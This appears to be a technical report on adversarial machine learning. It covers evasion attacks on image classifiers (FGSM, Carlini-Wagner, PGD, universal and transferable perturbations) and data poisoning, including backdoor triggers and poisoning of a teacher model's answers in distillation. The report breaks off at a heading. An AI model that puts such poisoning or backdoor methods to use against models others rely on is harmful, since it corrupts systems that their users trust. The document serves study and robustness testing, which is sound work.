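# Adversarial examples against trained classifiers, and how they differ from misleading a model during training

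## Changing a classifier's input and changing what it learns from

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a trained machine-learning model gives a wrong answer to it. A familiar example is a photograph that an image classifier puts in the wrong category because of changes too faint for a person to notice. Security researchers call this kind of attack evasion. Poisoning happens earlier, while a model is still learning. Someone alters the training examples, their labels, or the answers of another model that the learner imitates, so that the finished model performs worse or behaves as the poisoner wants. Evasion and poisoning share much of their mathematics, but whether a model hardened against altered inputs is also hard to mislead during training depends on how each attack works.

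### Classifiers, training and imitation

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image or the word counts of an email, and returns a class, such as "cat" or "spam". Most classifiers compute a probability for every class and return the most probable one. The function contains adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them, and training searches for good values for them. Training uses a loss, which is a number that is large when the classifier is wrong. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Training computes the gradient on a small batch of examples, moves every weight a little in the opposite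 direction, and repeats this many thousands of times.

The same calculus gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which measures how fast the loss changes as each pixel brightens. An attacker can start to build an adversarial example by keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the pixels along this gradient to increase the loss.

A classifier is fixed if its weights do not change during an attack. It may be fixed only for a time, since many products are later retrained on data collected during use. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes such retrained classifiers as natural targets for poisoning.

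How much an attacker knows also matters. With white-box access, the attacker knows the whole system, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. With black-box access, the attacker sees only outputs, which may be probabilities or just the top answer, but can still estimate gradients from repeated queries. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, called a surrogate, and craft an altered input that fools it. That input often fools the real target too.

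Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the answers that another model, the teacher, gives to a set of inputs. For a handwritten 7, a teacher might return 0.90 for "7", 0.08 for "1" and 0.02 for "9". These probabilities are called soft labels, and they carry more information than the answer "7" alone because they also record that this 7 looks a little like a 1. The student's loss is smallest when its probabilities match the teacher's. With language models, the teacher's output is usually text, which may include a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. The student's trainer needs only black-box access to the teacher. Whoever controls the teacher's answers controls part of what the student learns from. The phrase "training signal" covers inputs, labels, a teacher's probabilities and a teacher's text.

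### One optimisation problem inside another

Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the classifier's output on input $x$ with weights $\theta$, $L$ for the loss and $y$ for the correct label. The evader looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; L\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big), \qquad \theta \text{ held constant.}$$

The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed, measured by a stated norm. On small images the common budget is 8/255 per pixel value, which means no value changes by more than 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The optimization problem has one level because nothing else changes in response when the evader changes $\delta$. The evader can also solve it separately for each input.

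Some papers instead look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, early contributors Biggio and Roli (2017) argue that this is a poor test of security. A real evader, they say, has no reason to stop just past the boundary and will change the input as much as the limit allows to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer. Their objection seems fair, because the smallest successful change shows how sensitive a model is, whereas an operator wants to know how accurate it remains under the worst change within a given limit.

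The poisoner's problem has two levels. In the form used by Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, the poisoner picks a perturbation $\delta_i$ for each training input $x_i$, within the budget, to solve

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; L\big(f(x;\theta^*(\delta)),\,y\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

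The second line describes ordinary training, which fits the weights to the altered data as well as possible. The first line describes the poisoner's aim, which is to make those weights perform badly on average over fresh inputs. The fresh inputs are not perturbed, so the poisoner affects how the model classifies them only through $\theta^*$.

In some variants, the poisoner adds new points instead of altering existing ones, or seeks particular errors instead of general damage. When the poisoner seeks particular errors, the first line covers only chosen inputs with chosen wrong labels. If the poisoner alters a teacher's answer, the perturbation applies to $y_i$ instead of $x_i$, and the two levels remain. The 2025 survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* still presents poisoning by optimisation in this two-level form.

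### A threshold on a line

A classifier for single numbers is enough to show the difference. Suppose it puts its threshold midway between the means of two classes. Class A has training points at 0 and 2, and class B has them at 8 and 10. The means are 1 and 9, so the threshold is 5. Suppose also that 5 is the true boundary between the classes.

The evader has an input at 4.8, which belongs to A, and moves it by 0.4 to 5.2. The classifier now labels it B. The threshold is still 5, and the classifier labels every other input as it did before. The evader has to alter a second input to cause a second error.

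The poisoner adds the same 0.4 to each of the four training points, which moves the means to 1.4 and 9.4 and the threshold to 5.4. The test inputs are unchanged, but the classifier now labels every B input between 5 and 5.4 as A, and will keep doing so until someone retrains it. The practical effect depends on how many inputs fall in that range.

The effect of poisoning depends on the direction in which the training points are pushed. If the poisoner had pushed each point 0.4 towards the threshold, as an evader would to raise the original classifier's loss, class A would sit at 0.4 and 2.4 and class B at 7.6 and 9.6. The means would be 1.4 and 8.6, and the threshold would stay at 5. To shift it to 5.4, the poisoner had to move the class B points away from the threshold, which made them easier for the original classifier. A perturbation that is ideal against fixed weights can therefore be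 useless for poisoning. The damage comes from a mismatch between the training data and the data the classifier later receives. If a badly calibrated sensor had also added 0.4 to every test input, 5.4 would have been the right threshold.

A poisoner who controls only part of the data has to move those points further. The threshold here is a quarter of the sum of the four training points, so a single point would have to move by 1.6 to get the same result. False labels have a much larger effect. One extra point at 10 with the label A raises the mean of class A to 4 and the threshold to 6.5.

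### Why nobody solves the two-level problem exactly for deep networks

The poisoner's task in the example was easy because the outcome of training was a formula in the training points. A few other models are nearly as easy to poison. A support vector machine, which places its boundary to leave the widest possible margin between the classes, satisfies a known set of equations once trained. The poisoner can differentiate those equations to see how the boundary will shift as a training point moves. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) reports that Mei and Zhu proved in 2015 that the two-level approach yields optimal attacks on simple models like these.

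There is no such formula for a deep network. Its final weights result from many small training steps, each of which starts where the previous one stopped. To find out how changing one training image would affect the final weights, the poisoner has to follow the effect through all of these steps. Fowl and colleagues explain that this means unrolling the whole of training and differentiating back through it, just to make one small improvement to the perturbations.

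CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. In batches of 128, a hundred passes over the data take about 39,000 steps. For a network of ten million weights at four bytes each, storing the weights at every step would take about 1.6 terabytes. Differentiation also needs intermediate results, which would take more space, and the poisoner would want to repeat the whole process hundreds of times.

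One can try to skip the chain and use only its end point. At a minimum the gradient is zero, and differentiating that condition tells how the minimum moves:

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\delta} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{train}}}{\partial\theta\,\partial\delta},$$

where $L_{\text{train}}$ is the training loss and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the weights. Ten million weights give $H$ a hundred trillion entries. Approximations avoid writing the matrix out, but Biggio and Roli report that for deep networks gradients obtained in this way are unstable as well as expensive. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026), which deals with agents that learn by trial and error, still names this derivative as the primary difficulty.

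Faster hardware would not remove the difficulty, because two-level problems are in general NP-hard, meaning no known method solves all of them in reasonable time. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) cites a 1991 proof that this holds even when the outer problem is linear and the inner one quadratic. It is also unclear which network the poisoner should solve for. A deep network's loss has many minima, and the one the learner reaches depends on random starting weights and the order of the data, neither of which the poisoner normally controls. *MetaPoison* (2020) sensibly concludes that a poisoner needs perturbations that carry over to networks not yet trained, more than a perfect solution for any one network.

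Poisoners therefore use approximations. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) used a then-recent technique that runs the learning procedure in reverse to recover the gradient more efficiently. It presented the resulting attack as the first to poison neural networks directly. The attack was still computationally demanding. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, it crafted one poisoned point at a time and was tested on a neural network with only a single layer. *MetaPoison* computes the effect of the poison over only a few training steps rather than the whole of training. Fowl and colleagues drop the inner level altogether. They train one model on clean data, freeze it, and run an ordinary evasion attack on the training images. This proved a strong attack on image networks, although the threshold example suggests it should work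 poorly.

The intractability of finding the best poisoning attack therefore makes a classifier's vulnerability harder to evaluate, but does not protect it. To estimate how much altered inputs could hurt a fixed classifier, a tester can at least follow the gradient of the attacker's actual objective. For poisoning, the tester can only measure the damage done by the approximate attacks devised so far, unless the classifier was trained with a method that provably limits the damage.

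### Who commits first

| | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | An input to a finished model | Training inputs, labels or a teacher's answers |
| Who suffers | Whoever relies on the answer to that input | Users of the trained model, on inputs that nobody altered |
| When the harm appears | At once | After someone trains on the altered material, perhaps much later |
| Who moves last | The evader, who faces frozen weights | The learner, who can choose a training method after seeing the data |

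In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) worked out the consequences of the last row for Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that people used to perturb their photographs before posting them online. The tools were meant to ensure that if a company scraped the photographs and trained a model on them, the model would fail to recognise the same people in unaltered pictures. Fawkes alone had over 500,000 downloads.

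Once a photograph has been scraped, the poisoner cannot revise its perturbation. That perturbation has to work against every training method invented while the person's face stays recognisable, which is decades. The trainer can wait for a method that defeats the old perturbations, apply it to the old photographs, and ignore newer, better-protected ones, so the usual arms race never starts. A trainer who doesn't want to wait can run the public perturbation tool on other people's faces and teach a model to match the altered and unaltered versions.

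Both strategies worked in the experiments, which used more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities and repeated each test with 20 different people as the protected user. Fawkes, released in July 2020, failed against a face-recognition model that appeared in March 2021. LowKey came out in January 2021 and failed against a model built on CLIP, an OpenAI image model released the same month. With evasion, the advantage is reversed, because the defender has to commit to a model and the evader studies it before acting.

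This argument extends beyond faces only if the learner can keep old data, the subject matter changes slowly, and the learner either suspects interference or will get a better method anyway. Someone who trains once on scraped data, notices nothing and releases the model never uses the advantage of moving last. Small, targeted poisonings are hard to notice, and Vassilev and colleagues call them notoriously challenging to defend against. A teacher model that answers queries is somewhat different from a posted photograph, because the poisoner who owns it cannot take back past answers but can change future ones.

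The photograph example also shows how the usual labels, "attacker" and "defender", can mislead. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues follow convention in calling the user the "attacker" and the face-recognition company the "defender", but they note that the company is breaching the user's privacy. Fowl and colleagues consider a social-media firm that perturbs its users' pictures so that scrapers cannot profit from them. The owner of a teacher model may likewise alter the model's answers to stop competitors from copying it, in which case the poisoner is defending its own property. The terms "evader", "poisoner" and "learner" avoid the problem because they describe what each party does without implying who is in the right.

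### From spam filters to deep networks

Evasion is older than deep learning. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after Lowd and Meek, showed that spammers could get past the filters of the day with a few well-chosen changes of wording that left the message readable. Those filters were linear, meaning they gave each word a weight and added up the weights. The gradient of such a filter is its list of weights, so the words to change first were those with the largest weights.

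Poisoning attacks followed within a couple of years. In 2006 researchers misled systems that automatically generated signatures of malicious software, and in 2008 Nelson and colleagues showed that spam padded with ordinary words could teach a filter to block legitimate mail. These early attacks relied on insight into a particular system. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov introduced a general method in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), which applied the two-level formulation to a widely used type of classifier. They trained classifiers on 100 images to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, then added one image with a false label and adjusted the image by following the gradient. In the runs they present, that single image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, well above the rate it produced before the adjustment. The training set was tiny, results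 varied a good deal between runs, and the poisoner knew all the training data, an assumption they describe as generally unrealistic.

By 2013, Šrndić and Laskov had built a detector for malicious PDF files, and the most aggressive evasion they could conceive got only 0.025% of malicious files past its nonlinear version. They guessed that the nonlinearity was the reason, since an attacker would find it hard to invert. Biggio and Roli recall wondering what would happen if an attack targeted the nonlinear classifier directly. An attacker can use the classifier's gradient to choose how to change the input, even when the decision boundary is curved. Within the year, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, used gradient descent to evade both nonlinear support vector machines and neural networks in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013, posted online in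 2017). The paper described attacks with perfect knowledge of the target and attacks with limited knowledge, which worked through a surrogate classifier. Far from any training data, a classifier's output is more or less arbitrary, so an input altered to lie there may fool the surrogate but not the target. To reduce this risk, they added a term to the objective that pulls the altered input towards regions with many legitimate examples.

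Also in 2013, Szegedy and colleagues independently found that deep image networks misclassified images that had been changed almost invisibly. They were trying to interpret the networks and were not thinking about security. Their work made the subject famous, and many papers date the field from the work's formal publication in 2014, though Biggio and Roli call that dating a misconception.

### The NIST taxonomy

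The literature has since grown very large, and its vocabulary has changed. To standardize the terms, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy as voluntary guidance. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev and colleagues, separates predictive systems, which include classifiers, from generative ones. It sorts attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

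In predictive systems, evasion happens at deployment. It violates integrity, meaning that it makes the system produce the predictions the attacker wants, and it requires control of test data. Poisoning happens during training and takes several forms. Availability poisoning degrades the whole model until it is useless. Targeted poisoning changes the answer on a few chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, is present. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the weights directly. In clean-label attacks, the poisoner can alter examples but cannot control their labels.

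In a backdoor attack, the attacker has to plant a trigger during training and present it again at deployment. According to the taxonomy, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

Distillation is harder to place in the taxonomy, which lists model extraction, where someone queries a model to learn how it works, as a privacy attack. The attacker there is the party that copies. The taxonomy's index of attacks has no entry for a teacher model's owner who alters its answers to spoil the copy. This report counts that as poisoning, because the learner fits its weights to material that someone else has altered. The two-level problem applies to these answers just as it does to a doctored photograph.

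## Attack experiments on trained image classifiers

The most direct way to test a fixed classifier for weak spots is to alter an input until the classifier's answer changes. Researchers devised most of the standard methods for doing this to images between 2013 and 2017. The networks they attacked are long out of date, so the error rates are only of historical interest, but the methods are still in use. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, illustrates the problem with an attack from 2014. The image network VGG-19 recognises a robin with 98.23% confidence, but misclassifies it after the attack changes each pixel value by at most 4/255.

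Such experiments need a measure of how far the altered image is from the original. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) describes three common norms. The $L_0$ norm counts the altered pixels. The $L_2$ norm is Euclidean distance, which stays small when many pixels change a little. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, however many values change. Papers usually scale pixel values from 0 to 1, so the smallest change an ordinary image file can record is 1/255. The common budget of 8/255 is an $L_\infty$ limit on this scale. An attack is targeted if it aims for a particular wrong class and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

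### The nearest image with a chosen wrong label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, treated the attack as a search for the nearest wrongly classified image. Write $C(x)$ for the class that the network returns for image $x$. For a chosen wrong class $t$, they looked for the smallest perturbation that produces it:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x+\delta)=t,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n.$$

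The last condition keeps every pixel value valid. The condition on the class is harder to handle, because it is either true or false and gives an optimiser no slope to follow. They therefore replaced it with a penalty:

$$\min_{\delta}\ c\,|\delta| + L\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,t\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n.$$

The loss here is computed for the wrong class $t$, so it falls as the network becomes more confident in that class. The constant $c$ sets how heavily the optimization penalizes changes to the image. Too large a value leaves the image almost unchanged and correctly labeled, while too small a value changes the label but alters the image more than necessary. The experiments tried a series of values of $c$ to find the one that gave the closest image classified as $t$. For each value, they used box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that estimates a function's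 curvature from past gradients and keeps each variable within upper and lower limits. This procedure would be exact for a convex loss, where any local minimum is also a global minimum, but it gives only an approximation for a deep network.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports attacks on small networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits; on the photograph classifier AlexNet; and on a network of about a billion weights trained on images from YouTube. The attack succeeded on every image tested. For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps, and the network labelled all the altered pictures shown in the paper as ostriches.

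On MNIST, average changes of about 0.06 reduced some of the classifiers to zero accuracy. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large, made the digits hardly readable to people. The classifier still got 51% of them right, so the direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might resemble the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on a line although a randomly chosen point is almost never rational. That would explain how a network could do well on a test set and still fail on inputs very close to nearly every image in it. They said they did not know how often adversarial examples occur. Their experiment could not have measured this, because finding failures with an optimiser does not show how common they are among ordinary inputs.

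### One step along the sign of the gradient

L-BFGS needs many gradient computations for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, got by with one. Instead of looking for the smallest successful change, they fixed the $L_\infty$ budget $\epsilon$ and spent all of it at once:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x;\theta),y)\big).$$

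The fast gradient sign method raises a pixel value by $\epsilon$ if the loss increases with that value and lowers it by $\epsilon$ if the loss decreases. Using only the sign of the gradient makes sense because the limit on changes applies to each value separately. If the loss were a linear function of the pixel values, changing each one by the full $\epsilon$ in this way would increase the loss as much as the limit allows.

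For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the one step is the worst possible change within the budget. One such model, trained to tell 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% after a step of 0.25. With the same budget on all ten digits, a maxout network, a type of deep network, misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 0.1 on preprocessed images gave an error rate of 87.15%. For GoogLeNet, a much larger network for photographs, Goodfellow and colleagues show a picture that is misclassified with a budget of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

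The MNIST limit of 0.25, or about 64/255, is large by later standards, eight times the limit now usual for small colour pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that MNIST images are essentially black and white, so people can still read the digits easily. That argument would not apply to colour photographs, where a change of that size is easy to see.

### Why many tiny changes add up

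Goodfellow and colleagues used the method to support their argument that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Earlier guesses had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

A linear classifier's score for an image is a weighted sum of its pixel values, $s(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. If the attacker sets each $\delta_i$ to $\epsilon$ times the sign of $w_i$, every product $w_i\delta_i$ is positive. With $n$ pixel values and weights of average absolute value $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$.

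A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and the attacker may change each value by 0.007, then each change can add 0.01 × 0.007 = 0.00007 to the score, and all of them together can add about 10.5. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a cat, the perturbation can raise it from −5, a probability of 0.7%, to about 5.5, a probability of 99.6%.

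If each value instead goes up or down by 0.007 at random, with equal probability, the contributions are still 0.00007 in size, but about half are negative and they nearly cancel. The sum of $n$ random signs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$, here about 388, so the score typically moves by 388 × 0.00007, or about 0.03, and the cat probability stays at 0.7%. The aligned and random changes are equally large under all three norms, but the aligned one moves the score 388 times as far. This ratio is the square root of the number of pixel values, so it is 28 for an MNIST digit, which has 784.

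The weights in the example stay the same size as the image grows. If they shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, random noise would move the score equally far at every image size, but the aligned change would still grow with $\sqrt{n}$. The argument therefore does not depend on the example's particular numbers.

A deep network is not linear overall, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Several of their results fit this linear explanation. As they moved an image further along the gradient-sign direction, the class scores changed in almost straight lines, and the wrong answers filled a broad continuous range rather than the tiny pockets implied by the comparison with rational numbers. Training a maxout network on images with random noise of the same maximum size hardly helped, as one would expect if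 random changes mostly cancel. The resulting networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial images, depending on the type of noise. Averaging twelve networks did not help much either, since an attack on the whole group produced an error rate of 91.1%. Radial basis function networks, which respond only to inputs near a learned centre and are far from linear, got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but with an average confidence of only 1.2% on their mistakes.

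The calculation proves that linearity is enough to produce adversarial examples in high dimensions, but not that it causes all of them. Researchers later found perturbations that raise the loss even though they point against the gradient at the original image, which would be impossible in a purely linear model. Testing a rival explanation, that networks rely on real but fragile patterns in their training data, requires training new models on perturbed images. Attacks on a trained network can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the attacks should succeed under either one.

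### Carlini and Wagner's search for smaller changes

The fast gradient sign method gives up precision for speed. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to looking for the smallest successful change and investigated why earlier searches had missed smaller ones. Their objective has the same two ingredients as that of Szegedy and colleagues, although the constant now multiplies the penalty for failing to reach the target class:

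$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,g(x+\delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n.$$

Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for the penalty $g$, and the best produced changes about a third the size of those from the worst. The worst was the ordinary training loss, which earlier work had mostly recommended. They attribute its poor performance to its gradient. Close to the original image, they measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$, so the optimiser does not move unless the constant $c$ is enormous. Near the nearest adversarial example, the gradient is about $2^{-1}$, so with a constant that large the penalty far outweighs the size of the change, and the optimiser moves quickly towards the target class however much that alters the image.

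They preferred a penalty built from the scores $Z_i$ that the network computes just before it converts them into probabilities:

$$g(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\;-\kappa\Big).$$

The difference inside the brackets is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the target class $t$. It is positive while the attack is failing and reaches zero at the decision boundary. With $\kappa=0$, the penalty stops decreasing there. An attacker who wants a more confident mistake can use a larger $\kappa$, which pushes the image further into the target class. Experiments also support using scores instead of probabilities. Along a straight line from an original image to an adversarial one, the target's score changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat near the original image.

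To keep the pixels valid, they wrote each altered value as $\tfrac12(\tanh w_i+1)$ and searched over $w_i$. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, any $w_i$ gives a value between 0 and 1. In the experiments that compared the penalties, each search ran for 10,000 steps, and twenty rounds of binary search narrowed down $c$. The finished attack can also start from several random points near the image, in case one search gets stuck. At the end it rounds each value to one of the 256 levels that an image file can hold. Rounding hardly mattered for earlier attacks, which made larger changes, but it could undo some of these smaller ones, so the attack repairs the result one pixel at a time where necessary.

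Gradient methods handle the $L_0$ and $L_\infty$ norms badly, so the attack is adapted for each. For $L_0$, it runs the $L_2$ version, freezes the pixel whose change helped least, and repeats until it can no longer find an adversarial example. For $L_\infty$, it penalises only the changes above a threshold, and lowers the threshold by a tenth after each round in which every change is below it.

On 1,000 photographs that Inception v3, a well-known classifier for 1,000 categories, had labelled correctly, the $L_\infty$ attacks gave these success rates and average sizes of change:

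| Attack | Any wrong class | Randomly chosen class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 100%, 0.004 | 2%, 0.064 | 0% |
| Repeated gradient sign steps | 100%, 0.004 | 99%, 0.01 | 98%, 0.03 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100%, 0.004 | 100%, 0.006 | 100%, 0.01 |

Even the crudest attack can easily cause some error. The methods differ when the attacker wants a particular error, and most of the gain then comes from taking more than one step. Carlini and Wagner's method has a smaller advantage over repeated gradient-sign steps, and for the easiest target classes on CIFAR-10 the repeated steps found slightly smaller changes, about 0.008 compared with 0.009. Carlini and Wagner's attacks were clearly better under the other norms. Changing an average of 48 pixels out of 89,401 was enough to make Inception v3 choose some wrong class.

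Carlini and Wagner also write that they could give a photograph any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel value, which changes the value by 1/255, or 0.0039. The average change they report is consistent with this when any wrong label will do, but it is 0.006 when the target label is chosen at random, so many images must have needed a larger change. None of the attacks took longer than a few minutes per image on 2016 hardware.

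A successful attack shows that some perturbation within the distance tested fools the classifier. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that none exists, since a better search might have found one. Carlini and Wagner, for example, developed their method partly to defeat a published defence that had stopped earlier attacks. Only a proof can establish that no perturbation within a given distance works, and at the time proofs for deep networks relied on approximations.

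### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, returned to the fixed budget and asked how much loss an attacker can cause within it. Their attack, projected gradient descent, repeats a small gradient-sign step and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the allowed region:

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{k}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{k};\theta),y)\big)\Big).$$

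Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and $\Pi$ replaces a point outside the allowed region with the nearest point inside it. The search starts at a random point in the region. For an $L_\infty$ budget the projection is simple, because each pixel value has its own lower and upper limit.

Suppose a pixel has the value 100 on the scale of 0 to 255 and the budget is 8, so its value must stay between 92 and 108. The random start puts it at 103. With steps of 2 and a positive slope, it moves to 105 and then to 107. The next step would take it to 109, but the projection returns it to 108. The other pixels move too, and the attack recomputes the gradient after every step. If the slope for this pixel turns negative, its value starts to fall. The fast gradient sign method would have moved the pixel from 100 to 108 in a single step, with no later steps to correct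 the change.

Researchers had already tried repeating the gradient-sign step, and Mądry and colleagues tested how good the resulting attacks were. A deep network's loss has many local peaks within the allowed range of changes to an image, so an attack that climbs the nearest peak might miss a much higher one elsewhere. The team took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and attacked each image from 100,000 random starting points. The peaks they found were far apart, in directions nearly at right angles to each other, but the final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. An image therefore has many different adversarial versions that are about equally damaging.

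From this they conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better than projected gradient descent. They concede that such attacks could miss isolated points where the loss is higher. Accuracy also depends on whether the predicted label changes, so a small increase in loss can matter for an image close to the decision boundary. In their tests on an MNIST network they had adversarially trained, accuracy was 93.2% under 40 steps from one starting point and 90.4% when the attack could try 20 starting points. With 100 steps and 20 starting points, it fell to 89.3%. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) likewise reports that random restarts help most attacks, especially against models trained for robustness.

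These refinements were not needed against an unprotected network. A single gradient-sign step with a budget of 0.3 cut the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' plain MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%. The stronger attack matters for testing claims that a network is robust. With a budget of 8/255, their hardened CIFAR-10 network kept 56.1% accuracy under the one-step attack but only 45.8% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent.

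They also give an example of a misleading result from a weak test. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy with a budget of 0.7 per pixel value, measured only with the fast gradient sign method. With any budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell the images apart. The reported accuracy was high only because the attack was weak.

### One perturbation for many images

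All of these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that a single perturbation can change a network's answer on most natural images while remaining almost invisible. They looked for a vector $v$ such that

$$C(x+v)\neq C(x)\ \text{ for most images } x,\qquad \|v\|_p\le\epsilon.$$

*A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) gives 10/255 as a popular limit on the change to each pixel value. The "fooling rate" counts every image for which the attack changes the classifier's answer, whether or not the original answer was correct. It is not quite the same as an error rate, because a few answers may have changed from wrong to right.

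According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the algorithm goes through a set of images, computes a further change for each one with an ordinary single-image attack, adds it to the running total $v$, and adjusts $v$ to stay within the budget. It repeats this until the fooling rate passes a chosen threshold. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that about 2,000 training images were enough for a fooling rate of at least one half. It also describes a later method that needed only a few images, and another that needed none.

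In the linear example, the worst change is $\epsilon$ times the sign of each weight. It does not depend on the image, so the perturbation is universal. Finding universal perturbations for deep networks was more surprising. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues infer that the decision boundaries around different images must be geometrically related, since one direction crosses so many of them.

An attacker computes a universal perturbation $v$ once and then only has to add it to each new picture. It is used much like the trigger of a backdoor attack, but it does not require tampering with the training data, because it exploits what the network learned from clean data.

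### Perturbations that carry over to other networks

Szegedy and colleagues had expected the exact form of a tiny perturbation to be a random result of one training run. To test this, they split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half and trained small networks on each half. They then made adversarial versions of the test images for one network and used them as input to another.

Perturbations made for a network trained on the first half of the training data transferred only modestly to a network of the same design trained on the second half. They produced a 5.9% error rate, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. Enlarging the perturbations from a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.1 raised the error rate to 43%, while random noise of the larger size gave 2.7%. In the opposite direction, the error rate rose from 8.2% to 27%. The smallest perturbation that fools one network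 only just crosses that network's decision boundary. Another network's boundary is nearby but in a slightly different place, so an attacker needs a larger perturbation to fool both.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested a wider range of models with much larger changes to the images. They divided MNIST training data into five separate sets of 10,000 images and trained a model of each type on every set. With gradient-sign changes of 0.3 per pixel value, adversarial images made for one logistic regression model were misclassified by the others more than 94% of the time. For deep networks the rate was at least 49%.

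Transfer between different types of model varied more. Decision trees, which classify by a sequence of yes-or-no questions, misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the altered digits, depending on which model the attack had used. Deep networks misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the attack on decision trees could make total changes only about a tenth as large as the other attacks could. Still, deep networks in this experiment resisted perturbations from other models better than the simpler methods did, contrary to the common impression that deep networks are more fragile.

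Goodfellow and colleagues explain transfer with their linear account. Networks trained on the same task learn roughly similar weights even from different samples, because otherwise they would not generalise. A perturbation aligned with one network's weights is therefore partly aligned with another's. They found that when a maxout network and a simple softmax classifier both misclassified an altered digit, the two chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network agreed with the maxout network 54.3% of the time when both were wrong. Both rates are far higher than uniform guessing among the nine wrong classes would give. But errors on altered digits tend to fall in a few classes, which produces some agreement even without shared weights. Goodfellow and colleagues claim only that linear behaviour accounts for a significant part of transfer.

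### Attacks without access to the weights

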